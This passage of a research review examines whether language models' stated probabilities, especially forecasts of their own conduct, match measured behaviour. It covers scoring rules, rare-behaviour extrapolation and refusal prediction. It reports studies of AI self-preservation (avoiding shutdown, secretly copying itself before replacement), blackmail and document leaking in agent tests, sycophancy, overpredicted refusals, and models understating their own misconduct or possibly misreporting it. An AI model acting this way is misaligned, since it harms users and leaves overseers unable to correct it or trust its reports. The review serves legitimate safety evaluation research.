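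Dai and Wang looked at two open models' token probabilities at the point where the model writes its number. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability among the most likely tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%, although multiples of five make up a slightly larger part of that scale. Dai and Wang suggest that models produce round numbers so often because these are common in training text. The token probabilities fit that explanation but don't test it, since they show the same pattern just before the model writes the number.

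These experiments cover only questions with known answers, none of them about the model's own conduct. The main runs also used temperature 0, which hides how much a stated number varies between runs. When Dai and Wang retested two models at temperature 1, both still tended to give round numbers (88.1% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five), and the advantage of the 0–20 scale was unchanged.

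### What rounding costs

To test whether the finer digits carry information, one can round a model's forecasts and see whether they get worse. This is more direct than checking whether the model prefers round numbers, because a model with that preference may still be informative when it writes an exact number.

Suppose that an event has a calibrated probability p and the forecaster writes q. Averaging over the two outcomes, as with Damani and colleagues' training reward, gives an expected Brier score of

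p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and the second is the penalty for stating q instead of p. Because the error is squared, the penalty for a small error is very small. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which uses the Brier score to rate language models as forecasters, gives an example in which two forecasters have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.40. If the better one states the true probability, the other must be 40 percentage points off.

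Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a forecast by up to five percentage points. If all moves in that range are equally likely, the average squared move is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. For rounding to the nearest twentieth, it is 0.05²/12, or about 0.0002. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated 95%, a squared gap of 0.10² = 0.01, which is about twelve times the average squared move from rounding to tenths. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100%, a squared gap of 0.21² = 0.044, which is more than fifty times that average.

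These rounding costs assume that every digit is accurate. Suppose instead that the digits exaggerate. Let r be the rounded forecast and d the part that rounding removes, so that a forecast of 73% has r = 70% and d = 3 points. Let the true probability be r + βd, where β is the share of the extra detail that is real. Writing the full number costs (1 − β)²d², and writing the rounded one costs β²d², so rounding changes the expected score by

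β²d² − (1 − β)²d² = (2β − 1)d²

Rounding does its full damage to the forecast when β is 1 and improves it when β is 0, because the digits are then noise. The break-even point is β = ½, where moving from 70% to 73% reflects a real rise of only 1.5 points. When β is between 0 and ½, a second digit carries some information but still makes the forecast worse, because the reader treats the whole stated difference as real.

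### Rounding human forecasts

The largest rounding test used human forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. The 1,832 participants answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

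US intelligence analysts usually express probability in words. Friedman and colleagues sorted the numerical forecasts into the categories those words imply and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that something is more likely than not, which gives two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. Official lists of terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", give seven. The seven categories are equally wide in an older list, while those at the ends are narrower in a 2015 list.

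The table shows the median rise in the Brier score across questions, so higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in a given year.

| Forecasters | Median Brier score before rounding | Seven categories, 2015 list | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
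| Trained groups | 0.100 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Better forecasters lost more from rounding, as one would expect if their numbers contained more information. But the percentages exaggerate the difference because superforecasters' scores were so close to zero. If someone gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Moving that forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score about fiftyfold but adds only 0.005. Superforecasters' median loss from rounding to seven equal categories was 32.2% for their most extreme forecasts and 1.0% for those near even odds.

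The time horizon matters for a similar reason. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, grouped 764,448 forecasts by how long the question still had to run. The first row leaves out the easiest forecasts, those of 5% or less made in the last two weeks.

| Time left | All forecasters, seven equal categories | All forecasters, three categories | Superforecasters, seven equal categories | Superforecasters, three categories |
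|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days or less | 2.6% | 11.7% | 40.7% | 312.3% |
| 83 days or more | 0.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 21.0% |

Precision still helped on questions with months to run, but much less. For forecasters as a whole, the 0.7% loss was not statistically significant.

These results are good evidence for using numbers instead of vague words, but much weaker evidence for keeping the second digit. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters, the average was 11.3, or steps of about nine percentage points. This probably understates their precision, because small losses are detectable only in people who made many forecasts. But the result is far from showing that the best human forecasters can tell 73% from 72%.

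Forecasters who wrote finer numbers were not necessarily more precise. About 74% of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five, and the people who avoided multiples of ten could not support more categories than others once the analysis allowed for skill and training. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reviews earlier work on the tournament and similarly notes that greater detail does not automatically bring better scores, although superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points. An hour of training in probability helped, while education and numerical ability made no clear difference.

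### Adding noise, and a better test

Rounding is crude because it treats the step from 50% to 55% like the step from 95% to 100%, although the second turns a one-in-twenty chance that the event won't happen into an impossibility. In a small sample, the result also depends on luck, because rounding a 75% forecast up to 80% improves the score if the event happens.

An alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts and find out how much they can take before the score suffers. The noise goes into the log-odds,

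x = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9, so probabilities near 0% or 100% can be far apart even when they differ by less than a percentage point. The analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, adds random noise that averages zero, converts it back and scores it. Repeating this many times gives an average loss for each amount of noise. A score that barely changes suggests that the digits smaller than the noise carried no useful information.

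With the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what actually happened, this test has a serious flaw. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

o·x − ln(1 + eˣ)

The noise leaves the first term unchanged on average, and the second term doesn't contain o, so the average loss is the same whether or not the event occurs. For example, if an 80% forecast moves up or down by half a unit at random, the score falls by 0.020 on average. The loss is exactly the same whether someone picked the digits at random or worked out the same digits carefully.

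Estimating β directly is better than comparing Brier scores before and after rounding. The estimate comes from a regression that tests whether outcomes vary with the part of the forecast that rounding removes. For forecasts around 75%, rounded to tenths, distinguishing fully accurate digits (β = 1) from pure noise (β = 0) takes about 1,800 independent cases with the regression and about 7,000 with the Brier comparison. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and 80% power.

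The analyst also has to score the digits on different data from the data used to interpret them. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the Brier score into calibration and "refinement", the score that remains after replacing each stated number with the frequency observed for it. Splitting forecasts into more groups can only improve refinement on the same data, even if the split is random. With 1,000 forecasts between 70% and 79% and a meaningless final digit, the apparent improvement averages about 0.0017, twice the improvement accurate digits would give.

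A brief literature search found no study that had run a rounding or noise test on language models' forecasts. Dai and Wang's experiment is too small for such a test. Only 3.5% to 11.3% of each model's answers on the 0–100 scale were not multiples of five, or between 110 and 350 answers. Showing that the final digits of such answers are accurate would take about 5,900 of them at an accuracy near 75%, and GPT-5.2 would have to answer roughly 100,000 questions to produce that many. A developer could do this, but until someone does, there is no good reason to read a model's 73% as more precise than "between 70% and 75%".

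### Small probabilities

Near zero, a scale of whole percentages is too coarse. Suppose a developer expects to run a model a million times. A 0.1% chance of a harmful act per run would mean about 1,000 incidents, and a 1% chance would mean about 10,000. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 has no number for 0.1%, and on a 0–20 scale the smallest number above zero stands for 5%.

The Brier score barely changes when a model states 0.1% for an event whose true probability is 1%. The error adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected score, an increase of less than 1%. The same error makes the expected logarithmic score about 25% worse. A model can therefore have an excellent Brier score and still misjudge how often a rare event will happen by a factor of ten.

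Training may make low forecasts more common without making their finer digits informative. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained with proper scoring rules as rewards gave many more low probabilities than the original model and were better calibrated overall. But its calibration curves group forecasts into bins of equal width, and 0.1% and 1% would normally fall in the same bin, so a good curve doesn't show that a model can distinguish between them.

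Counting incidents is reliable but takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 3,000 runs for a behaviour with a 0.1% rate, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by extrapolating from smaller tests, without ever asking the model how likely it is to misbehave.

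They start from the fact that a prompt which seems safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest values, so the method concentrates on those:

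1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, such as 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent, which is proportional to −ln p, has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. The next two steps give 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst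 prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A risk too small to notice in a test can therefore become realistic in use, when the model receives many more prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

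They also looked at conduct closer to the fraud example, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the background instructions that give a model its role, such as health assistant. The predicted highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the harder and more useful cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

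The choices were fairly mild. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the power-seeking option is to "create new policies" and the alternative is to analyse existing ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work. Their method also assumes that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or customers find new uses for the model. They checked the method only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular model may handle billions of requests a day.

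## Models' forecasts of their own conduct compared with what they do

Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest test so far of whether models' answers about their own conduct match the measured rates, and found that they mostly don't. If they did, asking a model would save most of the sampling that methods like Jones and colleagues' require.

### Nine tests and a forecast of 0%

Five of their nine tests need no tools. The model answers exam questions, keeps or drops a correct answer when the user objects, chooses between the answer it believes and one that earns more points, is pressured to assert something it doesn't believe, or decides on loans and parole for applicants who differ in age, sex or race. In the other four, the model works as an agent. Two use the same recordings of an airline assistant to count how often it breaks company policy and how often it passes the customer to a human. Another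 counts how often a model under pressure uses a forbidden tool. In the last, the model has chances to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with reasoning on and off, for a total of twelve entries. They compared fifteen ways of predicting the measured rates, some of which work without querying the model.

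In one worked example, researchers described a sycophancy test to Llama-3.3-70B, in which a user disputes a correct answer, and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. It replied 0%, and gave the same figure for "a capable AI assistant". It also gave 0% for every other exam subject, so its forecasts could not show where it was more likely to give in. The researchers then showed it the exam questions, asked for a forecast on each, and averaged the forecasts by subject. These averages had a correlation of 0.20 with the rates at which it gave in when tested. The average rates for other models correlated more strongly with Llama's measured rates, at 0.37.

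Results across all nine tests followed the same pattern (a negative bias again means that the forecasts were too low).

| Source of the forecast | Correlation | Average error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
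| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models, about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

A correlation of 0.04 means the forecasts hardly rose or fell with the measured rates. Seeing the exact items helped, but the model still did no better when asked about itself than about AI agents in general.

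The method in the last row can't always replace asking the model, because it requires someone to have measured other models on the same test. The methods in the other rows can be used even for a situation that nobody has staged.

### Why the controls matter

A model may correctly forecast that it will give in more often on moral questions than on arithmetic, either because it has information about itself or because it learned from its training text that AI assistants tend to do this. The question about AI agents in general separates the two explanations, because a model with special knowledge of itself should forecast better when the question names it as the subject. With the exact items, the difference was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any benefit from naming the model is probably small.

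Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts with every other model's behaviour. With the exact items, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. This small difference suggests that the forecasts reflect little self-knowledge.

These comparisons are informative only where models behave differently from one another. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own, Blandfort and Pawar use

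1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, about 21% of the variation that can be measured reliably is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking airline policy. Failing to find self-knowledge on the exam questions therefore tells us little, while the failure on airline policy is more serious. The airline result has its own weakness, though, since each model's correlation there rests on only seven conditions and the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

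Blandfort and Pawar also used the noise ceiling to decide which results to score. Of the 108 combinations of model and test, they dropped six because the measured rates were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behavior being tested. Dropping the nine makes sense for a correlation, which needs rates that vary. But a forecast of 0% would have been exactly right in those cases, so the average error of 25 points may slightly overstate the error in models' forecasts. Even perfect forecasts in all nine would lower it only to about 23.

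Giving a model its own past results raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same results, so the model that produced them had no advantage in predicting from them.

Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording and settings on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored the held-out part once. Nine of the expected results held, one held partly and three did not. One of the failures shows why the held-out data was needed. In the first part of the data, models seemed to have a clear advantage in predicting themselves on two of the tests (0.21 and 0.17), but in the held-out part the advantage was −0.11 on one and 0.03 on the other.

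When models saw the exact items, their forecasts still helped slightly to predict their own behaviour after accounting for the other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). This could reflect some self-knowledge, but it might instead come from skilled reading of the items. Forecasts made from a description alone added nothing detectable. The three leading models did not forecast themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, but the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest advantage.

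### A bias in the model's favour

On the six tests where a high rate means bad behaviour, models working from a description forecast rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high number is flattering, their forecasts were 7 points higher for themselves, so they don't simply give lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned tests, although all six differences were in the same direction.

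A model's forecast for itself can be more accurate than its forecast for AI agents in general, even when it is more flattering. When models could earn points by giving answers they believed were wrong, their forecasts for themselves were 2 percentage points too low on average, while those for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. Across all the tests, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the bias but slightly increased the average error. Some errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other, which improves an average over many behaviours more than it improves any single forecast.

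Many of the low numbers probably come from how a model interprets the question. In an experiment on wording, 72% of the forecasts about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. A model asked "would you" tends to state a rule, such as "I would not", and 0% is a natural way to express it. When the question is about agents in general, the model is more likely to estimate a frequency. A tester who reads "0%" can't tell whether the model stated a rule or estimated a frequency.

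On the test that rewards wrong answers, models' forecasts fell sharply once a fuller description made clear that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. A small Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%, and a small DeepSeek model's from 44% to 8%. If the models had been misunderstanding what the tester meant, the fuller description should have improved their forecasts.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model receives a list of behaviours and says only how many it would do. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives a forecast of that behaviour without a direct admission. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour (interval −0.09 to 0.10). That counts against the idea that models have accurate forecasts and withhold them out of embarrassment,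 but it doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting, since a model could also give a false count.

### Training models to predict themselves

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The study asked models such as GPT-4o and Llama 70B to predict features of their own replies to a prompt, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour the option that brought in more money. Before any training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

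To test whether the models had used anything beyond those examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same information about the first. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still well below Llama's own.

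The trained models were also fairly well calibrated. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked repeatedly what the second character of its reply would be, it should answer "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training reduced Llama's average deviation from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for a model trained to predict Llama. But these probabilities are shares of repeated answers. The models didn't state any probabilities, so the result doesn't show that stated ones would have been as accurate.

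Binder and colleagues found that models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and that the training brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. The reason models can predict themselves is also disputed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later study in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond that similarity. On that account, Llama needs no special faculty to predict itself well, because no other model resembles it as closely.

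A newer experiment found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b". Models learned to predict such effects, including on new kinds of prompt. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, so a larger one might still show an advantage.

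Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict rates instead of single replies. They showed a model several example questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes", and trained it to give the measured rate. All four models became better at predicting their own answers on new categories of questions. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

Training on these records also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict. The measured behaviour moved by 5 points on average for Gemma and 27 for Llama-3.3-70B. After training, Llama's forecasts were compared with its behaviour from before and after training. One correlation was 0.93 and the other 0.74, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the forecasts partly described the model as it was before training, while the column labels in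 their results imply that the forecasts fitted its new behaviour better. Either way, a developer who trains a model on its record has to measure its behaviour again before trusting the forecasts.

The gains were also narrow. Forecasts of loan and parole decisions improved for all four models, but forecasts of sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently. Part of the improvement on loan and parole decisions came from the models becoming more like the others and therefore easier to predict. For Gemma, the correlation for its own forecasts rose by 0.41, while the correlation for a predictor based only on other models rose by 0.12.

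### Predicting refusals

Refusing a request resembles the fraud example more than guessing a second character does. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from harmless questions to plainly dangerous ones, with two paraphrases of each. Four models first predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a new conversation.

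Gondil measures discrimination with d′, which has the same formula as Dai and Wang's meta-d′. Here H is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. A d′ of 0 is chance level. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest d′, 3.5, which corresponds to predicting about 98% of its refusals and wrongly predicting a refusal for about 9% of the requests it answered. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 2.4, which corresponds to about 85% of refusals and 8% of answered requests.

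By that measure the models did well overall. They did much worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered, as the accuracy of their predictions shows:

| How often the model refused the request | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
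| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

The results in the middle rows are even weaker than they look. Gondil collected about 900 responses per model for 300 requests, roughly one for each wording. A request with three responses can only have a refusal rate of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so the middle rows consist almost entirely of requests that the model refused once or twice out of three. Someone who always predicted the more common outcome for each of these requests would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did no better. The two Claude models were somewhat more accurate, but each had only 32 to 38 such requests.

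The same arithmetic undermines Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but almost none could have, because three responses can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A tester would need dozens of runs per request to learn whether a model refuses some requests about half the time.

Confidence was a good guide to accuracy for Sonnet 4.5, which gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at that rating, and GPT-5.2 was fully confident in 80% of the predictions it got wrong. Llama's main fault was predicting too many refusals. It expected to refuse about 31% of the requests it almost always answered, which is the opposite of the denial that Blandfort and Pawar found. Refusing a dangerous request is good conduct, so a model that overstates how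 often it refuses may still be describing itself favourably.

Gondil didn't ask any model to predict another's refusals. Many of the requests were harmless or copied from a standard collection of harmful ones, and the models refused even those labelled "borderline" only 0.3% of the time, so another model, or a person, might have predicted most of the outcomes as well as the model itself did.

### Why the results differ

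The studies asked for different kinds of prediction, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

| Study | What the model predicts | Trained to predict it? | Better than an outside predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and Pawar, main tests | How often it does something across a class of cases | No | No |
| Binder and colleagues | One feature of a short reply to a given prompt | Yes | Yes |
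| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit to a given prompt changes its behaviour | Yes | No |
| Gondil | Whether it refuses a given request | No | Not tested |

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used and found that a model can become good at predicting its next reply without learning how it tends to behave. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its forecast rates and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

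They suggest this is because a model reading a prompt already computes much of what it needs to reply, so training may only have to connect that computation to a question about the reply. No single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations, so the model would have to imagine many cases and count the results, or remember a figure it was taught. This hypothesis hasn't been tested, but it fits Gondil's results, since a model that sees a request for bomb-making instructions may start to compute a refusal whether the user asks for the instructions or for a prediction of its reply.

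The remaining disagreement is about whether a model predicts its own single replies better than a similar model could. Binder and colleagues present evidence that it does, and Karvonen and colleagues present evidence that it doesn't. But an auditor who wants to know how often a model would report fraud needs a rate, and there is little sign that a model predicts its own rates better than a similar model could.

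### Can any questionnaire show how an agent will behave?

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a tester who draws conclusions about deployment from the answers has to assume that they carry over from a chat to an agent with tools and memory, and from the described situations to all the others that matter.

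They illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it will. An agent in that position would see a stream of office messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, along with a cheerful email about the next day's upgrade. Nothing would mention that it could copy itself. The agent would have to infer what was happening, think of the action, and carry it out in many small steps.

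They argue that the questionnaire could still work in two ways. The description might put the model into the same internal state as the real situation would, but small changes in wording often change a model's answers, and newer models increasingly recognise tests. Otherwise, the model has to predict its own behaviour, which requires having the necessary information and reporting it honestly. There is little reason to expect training to provide that information, because no record of a model's behaviour exists before the model does. A short description also fits many real situations, so a good answer would have to average the probability over all of them. For rare catastrophic acts, that average could depend on a few cases that the model is unlikely to imagine.

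Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the preferences models state often diverge from their behaviour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can state that taking turns would solve a coordination game but don't adapt their play. In a study of people that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also discuss, answers to hypothetical dilemmas likewise did not predict what participants did when they faced a real one.

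The best reply is that a questionnaire can predict behavior in situations it doesn't resemble. Psychologists measure extraversion with questions about parties, and this is justified because the scores correlate with how people behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept this and would welcome questionnaires whose scores are shown to correlate with how models behave. They suggest testing whether a questionnaire can identify models that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They also allow that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model that only chats.

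This reply refutes the claim that questionnaires can never work, but it means that each one needs evidence from measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar have supplied that evidence for self-forecasts, and it is mostly unfavourable. It also suggests that the difference between chats and agents is only part of the problem. Forecasts from a description had correlations of only 0.03 for sycophancy and 0.02 for taking points for wrong answers, although both tests use a plain chat. Asking which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely worked better, with an average correlation of 0.22, so a questionnaire built from comparisons might be more useful than one that asks for percentages.

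### What a self-reported 12% is worth

Suppose the auditor asks how often the model would hide an accounting error from its user, and it writes "12%". Such forecasts are off by about 25 points on average, so the auditor can't tell whether the model hides errors in 12% of cases or 30%, let alone 12% or 15%. Nor can the auditor treat 12% as an upper limit, since forecasts of bad behaviour tend to be too low. Adding a correction wouldn't solve this, because the average forecast was 2 points too low on one test and 42 points too low on another, and the auditor has no way to know which test is more like hiding an accounting error.

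Four test runs are enough to beat the typical self-report. If the auditor picks four cases at random from the relevant class, runs the model on each and counts how often it hides the error, the resulting estimate is off by an average of at most 21 percentage points, whatever the true rate. Four runs are still far too few for a safety decision.

The 12% can be used as a record of what the model presents as acceptable conduct, and as a provisional guess until someone measures the rate. If the rate can't be measured, the measured rate of a similar model is a better starting point. If that isn't available either, the auditor can show the model the exact materials and ask what capable AI agents in general would do, which gives a less flattering answer with about the same average error. Asking the model about itself is more useful when the auditor wants to know whether it will refuse one specific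 request, provided that the case is clear-cut and earlier checks have shown that this model's predictions are reliable.

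## Acting with a prescribed probability

A model that states a 70% chance of taking an action might be planning to choose at random with those odds, like the goalkeeper. Its poor record at forecasting itself would then matter less, but it would still have to carry out the plan. The simplest way to test whether a model can do that is to tell it to choose with a given probability and count its choices.

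### Choosing one of two letters

For *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster of Ivey Business School gave six models a task with no opponent, no prize and no right answer. He named two letters in the prompt and told the model to choose one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. He used nine values of π, from 1% to 99%, and started a new conversation for every decision. He also varied the letters and their order so that any bias toward one letter or position would cancel out on average.

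When the models reasoned before answering and the two probabilities were unequal, they chose the less likely letter in 52 of 14,400 decisions. They would have chosen it about 2,500 times if they had followed the instruction. Five of the six models, when told to choose a letter two times in three, chose it every time.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the prescribed probability of an option and how often the model chose it. Even a model that followed the prescribed probabilities perfectly would show a small gap by chance. This gap is larger for the commercial models because they made fewer decisions.

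| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly at 50%, would have an average gap of 15.4 points. None of the six models did better than that without the tool. The average also makes the failure look mild, because always choosing the likelier letter misses a 99% target by only one point, while it misses a two-thirds target by 33.

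The tool supplied a number but no advice. The models called it in nearly every decision and usually chose the named letter if the number was below π, which is the correct rule. They could therefore work out how to follow the instruction, but without the tool they didn't produce the required randomness.

Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average gap, which was 9.1 points when it had to answer at once. Even without reasoning, it didn't follow the instruction closely. It chose the named letter about 18% of the time when told 1% and about 12% when told 10%.

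A difference of one percentage point in the target probability can reverse a model's answer. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the target for "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time, and above 50% they switched to "1". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference. When the words "sun" and "moon" had equal targets, that model chose "sun" about 98% of the time, but it never chose "sun" when that word came first with a target of 49%.

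If a model treated its own 73% as a plan in this way, it would act as if it had written 51% or 99%, because all that would matter is that the number was above one half. With three options, the models in Yang and Zhang's experiment were less predictable and sometimes favoured an option that wasn't the most likely, but they still didn't match the target probabilities.

### Why random sampling does not help

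The software draws each token at random, using weights the language model assigns. It can produce a 70/30 split between two answers only if the model gives them weights of about 70 and 30, so the random draw alone doesn't make random choice easy for the model.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, its answer changed to B, so the stated probabilities did affect its answer. GPT-4o correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution instead of sampling from it.

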